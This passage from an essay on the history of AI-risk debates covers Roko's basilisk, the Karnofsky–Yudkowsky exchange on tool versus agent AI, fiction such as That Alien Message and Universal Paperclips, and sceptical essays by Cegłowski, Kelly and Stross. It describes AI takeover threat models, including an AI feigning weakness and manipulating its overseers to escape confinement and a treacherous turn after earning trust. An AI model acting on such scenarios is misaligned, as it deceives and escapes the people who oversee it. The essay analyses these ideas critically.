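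Using thought experiments is defensible because a writer can state the assumptions openly, and readers can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds. A thought experiment is also enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. But it cannot show that the thing is likely, and LessWrong members who had heard the paperclip example many times may have found this easy to forget.

The rule applied to every threat model that had appeared in novels, but it hurt some more than others. There were already essays supporting the idea of a single runaway agent, but a member who had learned from Stross to worry about automated companies had to build the argument from scratch, with fewer people to help.

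### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that combined several of these habits. Yudkowsky had been developing a decision theory in which two agents who can predict each other's reasoning may coordinate without any contact. Roko applied this to people today and a future AI. The AI would prefer to have been built sooner. If people could foresee that it would torture those who had known about it and failed to help, some of them would help, so the AI would have a reason to be the kind of AI that carries out the threat. People who had never thought of the AI could not be influenced this way and were safe, so reading the argument would put a person in danger.

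According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, Roko was using Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's proposal for an ideal AI goal, which was roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Most members who commented rejected the argument. They objected, according to the same entry, that such an AI would have no real reason to follow through on its threat. By the time it exists, people have already helped or failed to help, so torturing them would use up resources without changing the past. Someone who firmly ignores such threats also gives others no motive to make them.

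Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. He has since denied that he thought the idea was genuinely dangerous. The ban made the argument famous. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, kept a copy of the post, and its article *Roko's basilisk* traces the argument's names. LessWrong members first called it "the Forbidden Post". One of them had compared it to a deadly image in David Langford's science fiction story "BLIT", and the name "Roko's basilisk" came into use in early 2011. Searches for that name rose sharply only in late 2012.

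A 2014 Slate headline, cited in the scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, called Roko's basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* later credited it with introducing the couple. According to the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the idea was by then basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, and it was still unclear how seriously members had ever taken it.

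The ban seems to have helped the argument spread, though nobody can know how far it would have travelled otherwise, and a future machine that tortures people has obvious appeal as a story. The argument's first nickname referred to the ban rather than to the argument itself. The deletion also hid members' objections, so journalists who went looking found a forbidden idea with no visible refutation. Many outsiders came to associate the forum with a vengeful AI, although its members mostly discussed the threat from an indifferent one.

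The affair also supports the charge that LessWrong was closed to criticism, since a moderator deleted a post that attacked his own proposal. LessWrong responded very differently to two longer critiques.

### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

The Singularity Institute helped pay for the start of Goertzel's AI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of director of research there. After he described OpenCog on his blog, so many readers accused him of risking everyone's life that he wrote a full reply. One reader had compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust.

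Goertzel's essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted, attacks what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea," the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for this claim, so he assembled one from four premises: a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people; human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that had them only approximately would soon lose them; a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level; and a hard takeoff from any design without a proof of friendliness would probably produce something with no respect for human life.

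Goertzel found the first premise plausible. He doubted the second because human values have changed greatly over the centuries and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had clearly become as intelligent as a very smart person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He thought nobody yet knew enough to give odds on the last premise. He wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely.

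He also doubted that the proof could exist. It would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a precise definition of "friendly", which nobody had. He proposed building simple general AIs instead, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment before deciding whether to continue, pause or use a limited AI to guard against the others. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early systems than about a takeoff.

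LessWrong linked to the essay on 29 October 2010, and its members disagreed about it. One programmer replied that untested parts of software nearly always contain bugs, and that the part of a self-improving AI that spares humanity would be untested. This is a strong point against relying on early experiments, as is Yudkowsky's old example of an AI that cooperates only while it is weak. Other members found the gradual approach sensible and asked whether anybody had shown that friendliness could be proved. One wrote that if no systematic statement of the case existed, the institute (SIAI) should treat writing one as urgent. *Ben Goertzel* (2010), the post that introduced the essay, has a link below it to a post from three days later, "What I would like the SIAI to publish", which had 36 points.

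The institute eventually engaged with Goertzel. In January 2012 its director opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* by listing what the two men agreed on. AI companies have followed something closer to Goertzel's plan than to the institute's, building general systems first and studying their behaviour afterwards.

### Tools and agents

The most thorough critique came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Readers kept asking whether they should give to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012) advised them not to in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, published on 11 May 2012. He posted it only on LessWrong because he thought everyone interested would see it there.

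Karnofsky supposed that the institute had designed a Friendly AI, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument and found no error. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if anyone switched the machine on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. To illustrate the danger, he quoted a LessWrong member, Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers keep finding mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

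Karnofsky's main proposal was to build tools. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and explains the result, whereas an agent also carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. He argued that nearly all existing software could work as a tool, and that a tool would not try to deceive anyone because it has no wants. He thought a very capable tool could even help people solve the problem of friendliness. He complained that the institute's supporters assumed AI would be an agent. One paper they recommended to him, by Steve Omohundro, defined AI as a system with goals that it pursues by acting in the world.

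Some supporters had told him that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would not stop to apply a theory of friendliness.

He also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant to AI as people actually built it. He criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements and for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he didn't think they proved their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove that the essayist could play.

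Muehlhauser saw a draft of Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute and conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. A LessWrong member who called the critique "excellent" gave each objection its own thread, including *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, so that none would get lost.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for a "rare gift" and then argued that tools were less safe than they sounded. The difficulty is that the machine has to choose how to explain its result, and programmers have to tell it what makes one explanation better than another. Suppose it aims at accurate predictions, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. It might reply that he will certainly die soon. If he despairs and kills himself, the disease is gone at no cost, as the machine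 predicted. If it aims instead at outcomes that people would approve of, it may tell them falsehoods that lead to those outcomes. Asking it for plans that people can understand only moves the problem, and for hard questions, such as how a new protein will fold, no human could check the answer anyway.

He also pointed out that most software acts without first getting human approval. A car's stability control works without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Designers leave people out when the drawbacks of human advice outweigh its benefits.

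His defence of the institute's silence about tools was weaker. He said the idea could not be obvious, because it had not occurred to leading AI researchers or to science fiction writers with technical backgrounds, such as Vinge and Asimov. This does not quite break his own rule, since he cited the writers' judgement, not the events in their stories. But fiction writers need characters, so their judgement is poor evidence on whether an AI must be an agent.

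Each man was partly right. When language models first reached the public, they were mostly something like the tools Karnofsky had described, and nobody had written into them the kind of goal the institute expected. Companies then gave them the means to act, because customers wanted them to do the work and not only describe it.

Karnofsky kept talking to the institute, by then renamed MIRI, and in October 2013 he questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about its plans (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. By then he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year.

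In his longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky attributes little of his change of mind to the replies on LessWrong. He had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they knew of a strong counterargument, which he guessed was the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues had mostly not thought about the question. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, he thought its message was very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, only clearer, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Several took it seriously, and he saw none of them use his argument about tools. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He still thought tools might work,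 but was less confident that they would be practical.

These critiques make it hard to argue that LessWrong shut out its critics. But Karnofsky's was long, careful and written in the forum's own style, and most critics did not write that way. His change of mind also shows a drawback of ignoring credentials. For years he had treated the lack of qualified support as the most important fact about the institute, and he found much the same arguments persuasive once an Oxford professor had published them and AI researchers had responded.

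### Insularity

In a study of the culture of AI safety, Ahmed and colleagues describe effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and AI researchers as having merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student may find the subject on a forum, choose a career on the advice of people there, and later publish research for the same readers. This account fits LessWrong well, although most academic disciplines have a similar loop, and it can preserve a correct idea as easily as a mistaken one.

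In December 2025 the journalist Celia Ford weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a close-knit field in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer has ties to that field, since its main funder is Open Philanthropy under its new name. Ford found that LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, host quick, detailed and good-natured discussions that journals rarely offer, and that researchers who know one another can collaborate quickly. But she also reported that newcomers to one branch of the field tend to rediscover methods that other academics already have, and that a few ideas can dominate when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings.

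Most of this evidence comes from the 2020s, when the field had far more money than LessWrong's members had in 2010, and it may exaggerate how closed the early forum was. To join the Alignment Forum, which was created later, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A professional job in AI alignment is not enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they do not publish in the usual academic venues, one reason they gave was that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

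## Stories written for the online communities

Yudkowsky had warned his readers not to treat fiction as evidence, but he wrote a lot of fiction for them, and some of them wrote their own. Stories could reach people who would never have started reading a long series of essays. They were also open to the objection behind his warning, because an author who invents a world can make any argument succeed in it.

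In January 2008 Jim Fehlinger, a friend of the blog Amor Mundi, complained that some "hard-core" futurists had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The blog's post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) names Yudkowsky as one of them. Four months later, Yudkowsky published a science fiction story on Overcoming Bias.

### The reader in the machine's place

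In *That Alien Message*, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to brighten or dim, one star each second, and people record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304 digits. Ten years later another batch begins. The scientists work out that each batch is one frame of a video of a five-dimensional universe, and within a few frames they understand much of its physics.

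Yudkowsky then interrupts the story to give its moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple.

When the story resumes, the senders are trying to teach people to say "rock". People conclude that the aliens are not very bright and that our universe is a simulation on an alien computer. They pretend to be stupid too, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive by post, which produces nanomachines. The plan takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the aliens, so the people think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens do.

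The people in the story stand for the AI. One reader asked whether this was the point, and another admitted that the ending caught them "completely off guard". Presenting the AI as people makes its takeover feel like the patient work of sensible people whose jailers are dangerously foolish. It also makes the difference in speed easy to grasp, because anyone can imagine what humanity might do with a million years.

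Yudkowsky had to simplify a lot to get this effect. His people stay united for half a billion years, and every AI they try to build melts, because he needed to keep human characters in the story. One reader objected that the characters also bring a lifetime of rich experience to the puzzle, and that Einstein's mind, alone in a computer and shown one picture every ten years, would go mad. Another doubted that a video of a falling rock could reveal anything about the psychology of whoever filmed it. The second objection is more damaging, because the escape depends on manipulating the aliens, and knowing their physics would not help much with that.

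A third reader proposed testing this by showing a few such frames to a simple AI to see whether it came up with modern physics. The reply was that anyone whose AI could pass had either already solved the problem of friendliness or was as good as dead. The AI models companies have since built needed vastly more data than a few frames.

Yudkowsky's story reminded two readers of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, in which scientists also study a message from the stars but fail to understand it. Each writer chose the outcome that suited his theme.

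Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) also puts people in the machine's place, but has them carry out its task. Lantz, a game designer, based it on Bostrom's version of the paperclip maximiser. The player starts with an almost blank page and a button that makes one paperclip per click. Selling the clips pays for wire, advertising and machines that make clips automatically.

The player soon needs more computing power, which people grant only as they come to trust the machine. The player earns some of that trust by making clips and some by curing cancer. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review on the digital art site Rhizome, describes how a program that models strategic games then helps the player beat the stock market, which brings in money far faster than selling clips. The reviewer found that by this stage players have to retrain themselves to value paperclips above wealth.

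Then the player releases the HypnoDrones. The game calls them flying "brand ambassadors" and never explains how they work, but they put the world under the machine's control. Money disappears from the screen because there is nobody left to sell to. The player turns the Earth into wire and factories, then launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. Some probes drift away from the original goal, and the player has to fight them. When the universe runs out of matter, the player can take apart the remaining probes and factories, and finally the machine's processors and memory, to make the last few clips.

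While playing, a friend of the reviewer texted "I can cure cancer soon". In another text, the friend announced the release of some drones, after which it would "all be over". Players who do this have carried out a treacherous turn, but it doesn't feel like treachery because trust is only a number they need for the next upgrade. The game gets people to act for an evening like an agent that treats human welfare purely as a means, which an essay can only describe.

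Lantz's players accept their goal because a game has to have one, so they learn nothing about how a real machine might acquire such a goal. Runaway growth is also a convention of this kind of game, where the fun is in watching numbers get huge. In the terms of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, Lantz set *k* above 1. The Rhizome reviewer shared Hibbard's doubt that such a clever machine could misread its makers' intentions. But players keep making paperclips even though they know that nobody wants a universe of them.

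The reviewer also read the thought experiment as a horror story about accumulation and criticised Bostrom for not examining the economic system behind the race to build AI. That reading fits the early game, when the machine is a successful business, better than the later stages, when it has no competitors or customers.

### Offers from a superior mind

Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide* has no AI in it. Its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, opens by calling it a story of "an impossible outcome, where AI never worked". Yudkowsky says in his introduction that he wrote the novella to illustrate points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. The story conveys that intelligent minds need not arrive at the same values, the idea that had turned him from welcoming superintelligence to fearing it.

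A human ship investigating an exploding star meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer, and consider this the essence of goodness. The far more advanced Superhappies cannot bear any suffering. The crew is appalled by the Babyeaters, then discovers that the Superhappies are just as appalled by humans, who allow their children to feel pain. The Superhappies propose to change all three species. Humans would lose the ability to feel pain and would eat babies that were not yet conscious, while the Superhappies would take up art and humour. The Babyeaters refuse, so the Superhappies decide to change them by force.

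Readers who wanted to rescue the Babyeaters' children had to explain why the Superhappies should not rescue human children. The science fiction novelist Peter Watts praised the story in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*. One participant on his blog argued that people can call the Superhappies oversensitive only if they treat human standards of suffering as the norm.

Yudkowsky kept the dilemma clear by giving each species a single set of values and one decision to make. One reader asked why whole species made the decisions instead of individuals. Nobody in the story can emigrate, opt out or accept only part of the offer, although people usually can when societies with different values meet.

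*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) is a story by Iceman, the pseudonym of a writer who also posted *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016) on LessWrong. In the story, according to the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its cartoon *My Little Pony*, and a leading AI expert named Hanna builds an AI called CelestAI to run it. CelestAI's only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It may not copy people's minds into the game without their consent, but it understands human psychology well enough to persuade almost anyone to agree.

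Those who agree get lives that suit them better than their old ones, with friends CelestAI has created for them, so a reader struggles to say what they have lost. Meanwhile, CelestAI takes apart the Earth, and later other inhabited planets, for computing material. As in *Prime Intellect*, the machine's definition of "human" excludes aliens. *Friendship is Optimal*, a post on another science fiction writer's forum, calls the story a perfect example of what happens when people get a superintelligence's goal very slightly wrong.

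The essayist Gwern Branwen writes in *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon and its fans, that the story split readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. He says a typical reader thought it would be hell but still better than the present world. These are his impressions, not survey results. TV Tropes notes that some people had to be told that the author intended horror, though they may have understood the plot. *Varieties of Doom*, a much later essay on the ways AI could go badly, still calls the novella "quasi-utopian" and uses CelestAI's custom-made social circles as an answer to the misery of living beside superior minds.

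The story's main simplification is that CelestAI satisfies people's values extremely well, except that it turns them into ponies. In 2012, nobody knew how to make a machine satisfy people's values that well.

### A course in reasoning

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was by far the longest of these works. Yudkowsky posted its 122 chapters, totaling more than 660,000 words, on a fan fiction site between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. In his version, Harry's aunt marries an Oxford professor, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts with a scientific education.

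Very little of the book is openly about AI. Yudkowsky wanted people to reason better partly because he thought humanity might get only one chance with a superintelligence, and he used the plot to teach methods he had already explained in essays. In an early chapter, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a secret rule and lets her test other sets of three. She tries only sets that fit her guess, so she misses the actual rule, which is any three numbers in increasing order. Readers who made the same guess discover that they have made an error psychologists had demonstrated in experiments.

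The book also presents intelligence as the ability to find a winning move that nobody else has considered. Harry makes serious mistakes, but even as a child he repeatedly outwits institutions full of experienced adults. That probably made it easier for readers to believe in a single AI that outwits everyone, although Yudkowsky, as the author, could decide which of Harry's ideas would work.

Of the works discussed here, this story has the clearest record of use in fundraising. In the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute was trying to raise $125,000, which a donor would match, but had only $39,000. Yudkowsky offered to release chapters of the story faster if readers donated. He would release one every six days, or every five once donations reached $50,000, every four at $75,000, and every three if the institute met its target. These donations are weak evidence that readers accepted his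 views on AI, since some may just have wanted the next chapter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also advertised MIRI's work in his notes to HPMOR's readers. In earlier notes on the same page as *Author's Note Ch. 97*, he explained that a MIRI mathematics workshop would interrupt the chapters. On that page he also thanked Neel Nanda for turning the first 87 chapters into an e-book. Nanda later led a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. One career can't show how many readers took up the subject, and surveys of forum members are a better source for that.

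Shorter stories also helped recruit people. Members linked to *That Alien Message* in LessWrong's welcome threads in most years from 2010 to 2017, and in a discussion of engaging introductions to AI risk.

### Readers as editors

Members of these online communities could argue with an author while the story was still coming out. This set their stories apart from commercial novels, which a writer normally finishes with an editor before the public sees them, and from other science fiction about AI that was free online, such as *Prime Intellect*. LessWrong members edited *Friendship Is Optimal* before its release. In *Need help with an MLP fanfiction with a transhumanist theme*, another author asked the forum for arguments that characters could use against a magical transformation. According to HPMOR's notes, fan artists were rewarded with small parts in the Harry Potter story.

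Yudkowsky also asked readers to solve his plots. Near the end of the 2009 novella, the human captain has accepted the Superhappies' terms, and the Confessor, an officer who is allowed to stun anyone who goes mad, draws his weapon. Yudkowsky had written two endings, and the second would become the "True Ending" only if somebody suggested it in the comments within a day.

Readers filled the comment thread, *Three Worlds Decide*, with plans. They also questioned the physics and asked why two alien species had arrived on the same day. The answer was that the exploding star had acted as a meeting signal by making all the routes to it visible. Several readers found the key move, destroying the star of the human colony Huygens to cut the only route to the rest of humanity. In the True Ending, the Confessor stuns the captain and the crew destroys the star, killing billions of people.

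In 2015 Yudkowsky set the readers of his Harry Potter story a harder "final exam". Harry is naked, has only his wand, and faces Voldemort and 36 armed followers. Readers had sixty hours to find a way for him to avoid immediate death, or they would get a shorter and sadder ending. They succeeded, and some of their plans had Harry talk his way out, which one summary compared to escaping from the AI box. The exam gave a large crowd days to search for a move that Harry had to find almost at once, which is roughly the advantage Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence would have over its guards.

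These exercises tested readers' ingenuity better than they tested the author's assumptions, because nobody could solve the problem by showing that it would never arise. One commenter on the novella pointed out that Yudkowsky knew what was possible in his world, such as how quickly ships could travel, while readers had to guess.

### Persuasion by story

Another commenter on the novella reported agreeing with Yudkowsky more after reading it and took this as "a sign of manipulation and not of a rationality". The commenter added that philosophy presented as fiction affects people strongly even when the fiction is poor, citing the novelist Ayn Rand. In *Anyone else getting the feeling that EY is doing an accelerated wrap*, a thread about the Harry Potter story, a different reader cited Rand as encouragement, writing that she would have been "an unknown crank without the novels" and that values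 change "through stories, not Sequences".

Yudkowsky knew that authors tend to write futures that confirm their own tastes, and he tried at least one remedy. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he describes inventing a future that shocked him as much as possible by adding every arguably good idea that offended him, without deliberately making anything worse. This may reduce wishful thinking, but the author still decides which shocking ideas turn out well.

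Defenders of the stories usually say they only illustrate arguments that people can examine in prose. This defence works well for Hermione's number puzzle, which anyone can try on a friend. It also works for part of *That Alien Message*, because Yudkowsky states the mathematical limit on how much each bit of data can rule out. When members reread the story in 2012, the summary in *SEQ RERUN That Alien Message* kept a milder claim of this kind, about Galileo's law of falling bodies, but left out the escape, which is the frightening part of the story and is not supported by the mathematics.

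The story *Friendship Is Optimal* has a nonfiction counterpart in *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky restated his case against Hibbard's plan to train machines on smiling faces. *Magical Categories* explains why a goal that sounds kind might go wrong, but it does not address whether one games company could build a machine that wins over the whole world, as in the story.

Readers judged the stories more independently than the critics feared. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* reports that many people preferred the ending in which humanity accepts the Superhappies' terms, which Yudkowsky had meant to be worse. Iceman's readers disagreed about whether they had read a horror story. But these disagreements were about whether an outcome was good. The authors had already assumed that such a powerful mind could exist and would get its way, and outsiders doubted those premises most.

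## Sceptical essays by novelists and other outsiders

In blogs, magazines and conference talks, outsiders attacked the idea of an all-powerful machine. Several of the most widely read attacks came from science fiction writers, including Stross and Chiang, and others came from people who worked in the computer industry or wrote about it. Some critics thought superintelligence was impossible or very far off, while others were more concerned about how believing in it affected people.

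### Intelligence and power

In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb that he later posted on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists who wondered, before the first atomic test, whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. They could work out the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He then listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's case needed:

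1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle reproduce its behaviour.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would work and redesign itself at the speed of electronics, without years of schooling.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

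In January 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a point-by-point answer, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. It praised Cegłowski's account of Bostrom's argument but corrected the last premise. Bostrom had claimed only that self-improvement, if feasible, would be useful for many goals.

Cegłowski was most suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that any sufficiently smart mind can emulate a less intelligent one, even one built differently. He also doubted that intelligence alone gives anyone control over others. Stephen Hawking, he pointed out, could not talk a cat into a cat carrier, however well he understood cats. He thought the example fair despite Hawking's disability, because an AI on a server would have no body and would also have to get its way by talking. He gave the further example of Australian soldiers with machine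 guns, who failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. He also argued that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because their ability depends on a whole civilisation.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, developed the same doubt in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium. He attacked the idea of intelligence as a ladder, with animals at the bottom, people above them and AI higher still. He argued that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus this way, and that a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns. Kelly thought intelligence consisted of many abilities, mixed differently in different minds, so he expected AI to be alien rather than superior. He also expected engineering trade-offs to make a machine that did everything worse at each task than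 a specialised one.

Kelly's essay came out after MIRI's reply, but much of the reply applies to it too. MIRI's argument assumed only that some abilities are useful in many different tasks, not that intelligence is a single quantity. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. The human brain evolved before any of these existed and has no separate part for each, so some of what it does must be very general. A machine with more of that ability could plan and invent better than people can. It would not need a body, since anyone with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire people for physical tasks, such as getting a cat into a carrier.

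This refutes the cat argument, and MIRI added that people are easier to persuade than cats because they act on words and abstract ideas. The same answer is weaker against the desert island argument. An AI that can buy things is not stranded, but it depends on people who may stop selling to it once they notice what it is doing.

Kelly also asked why human intelligence could not already be near the maximum, since nothing else in nature seems to be infinite. Cegłowski had already given a good answer when explaining his third premise. Someone who had only seen a cheetah might think nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can, and evolution had no way to produce one. Intelligence presumably has some limit, but a machine would only have to be well above the human level to be dangerous.

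Kelly's best objection was to what he called "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is the only thing holding progress back. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the papers do not contain enough data. Someone has to do experiments, and a cell's slow metabolism limits how fast they can go. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so someone has to check them against reality. Kelly thought that inventing better minds would also require experiments.

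MIRI had only a partial answer to this. It pointed out that computers can gather some kinds of experience very quickly. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years sees 100,000. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many in under four hours, so a machine trained on a year of its records would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of practice. But this works only where somebody has already collected the data. MIRI also guessed that AlphaGo had trained on about as many games as its opponent Lee Sedol had played. That was badly wrong, as the program had played millions of games against itself. It could do that because a computer can play a game of Go very quickly, whereas an experiment on ageing takes years.

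Cegłowski also doubted that an AI could keep improving itself. He pointed out that he could not find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the process until he was the greatest neurosurgeon in history. He argued that neural networks seemed just as tangled, and that they were improving because companies trained fairly simple designs on huge amounts of data. MIRI replied that, unlike a surgeon, a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart, or build an improved copy.

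Cegłowski doubted that a very intelligent machine would be ambitious. His example was a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI agreed that people are not single-minded and hoped that engineers could build machines with similarly limited aims. But it expected commercial pressure to work against this, because customers pay for systems that solve more problems. It also thought that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness", and that a complex system can have a simple goal, as when a corporation tries to maximise its present value.

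Cegłowski asked how programmers who cannot make a secure webcam could write a permanent moral code for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. This objection supports those who warn about AI risk, because it is a reason to expect a powerful AI to go wrong. MIRI agreed that nobody should attempt such a code, and wanted early systems to have modest tasks and tolerate mistakes in their design.

### The character of the believers

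The rest of Cegłowski's case was about people. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming. Someone who considers only their argument will be convinced, but someone who looks at the robes will conclude that they are a cult. He took part of this from the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent member of the rationalist community. Alexander had noticed that crackpot histories convinced him completely and that the rebuttals then convinced him just as well, so he had decided to distrust his own judgement of such things.

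Cegłowski thought that belief in superintelligence led people to multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities until no other cause seemed worth their time. He complained of rich men who thought they were Batman. He especially worried about what he called "AI cosplay", in which believers start to behave as they imagine a superintelligence would. Bostrom's book lists six skills that an AI would need to take over the world, including strategy, social manipulation and hacking. Cegłowski thought some people in Silicon Valley were using the list as a checklist for themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI.

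MIRI replied that such objections work equally well against true and false ideas. It argued that if the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, anyone could have dismissed him because hardly anybody saves that many. It added that a sensible government would not base its nuclear security budget on the temperament of Leó Szilárd, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

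This is right about whether AI is dangerous, but Cegłowski was also asking who should have power. He thought people who reach strange conclusions by long chains of reasoning, and feel sure of them, were "the wrong people to be running a culture", which could be true even if their conclusions were correct. He also thought the subject distracted the industry from surveillance and from the ways people use machines to exploit one another. MIRI thought attention to one danger would probably draw attention to others, but neither offered any data.

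In the same talk, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was fun to think about and nobody could test it with the technology of the time. MIRI admitted that this was "a huge problem" for its work and said it tried to state its ideas precisely enough for others to refute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeated the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, and added that no single text sets out the standard argument. They had an obvious interest in the matter, since their critics were telling them their work would destroy the world.

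### A machine nobody would want

Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* in June 2011 because readers of *Accelerando* kept assuming he believed in one. He had taken part in the Extropians' online discussions since the early 1990s, so he knew the ideas he was rejecting. One of his arguments is about AI, and the other two concern copying minds into computers and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

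Stross argued that superhuman AI would have to develop from human-level AI, and that human intelligence comes from a body that evolved to keep primates alive, so much of it would be useless in a machine. He thought a company that spent a fortune on an AI would want it to do useful work, and would have no reason to make it sleepy, lazy or moody, or to give it motives of its own. He did not want a self-driving car that argued about where to go, or an abandoned software project that sued him for maintenance. If a machine might be conscious, people would have to ask whether switching it off was murder, and governments might restrict the research as they do research on human embryos. He could not prove that a hard takeoff was impossible, but he expected "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

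Other novelists made the commercial side of this argument. In 2013 Bruce Sterling wrote, in answer to the website Edge's annual question, that a singularity had no business model and that nobody powerful wanted one. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which first ran on Stross's blog, Naam argued that people were doing very little work on strong AI because they didn't have much incentive to.

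One reader, signing as Simon, replied to Stross's essay that he could name half a dozen people who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could, whatever the consequences, and that he was one of them. Another pointed out that Stross had considered only AI modelled on people and had not asked whether some other kind could improve itself. MIRI later listed five beliefs that its disagreement with Cegłowski depended on, including that companies have strong economic reasons to build agents that pursue an assigned goal on their own.

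Stross had treated several different qualities as if they had to come together. Hardly anyone wants to buy a machine that has moods or likes watching television, but many customers want one that can finish a long job without asking for help at every step. Such a machine could do great harm without being conscious or wanting its freedom. Six years later, in the talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Stross compared AI and the human mind to a Boeing 737 and a seagull, which both fly although only one of them lays eggs. The comparison supports his claim that AI will be unlike us, but AI could be dangerous without being like us.

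Stross suggested an AI whose sense of self is fixed on its owner, an idea he borrowed from the novelist Karl Schroeder and had used in his own novel *Rule 34*. The AI would experience the owner's needs as its own and would be no more likely to turn on the owner than most people are to shoot themselves in the head. This is a proposal for Friendly AI under another name. It assumes that engineers can decide what a machine cares about, and Yudkowsky had spent ten years arguing that nobody knew how to do that.

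### The corporation as the feared machine

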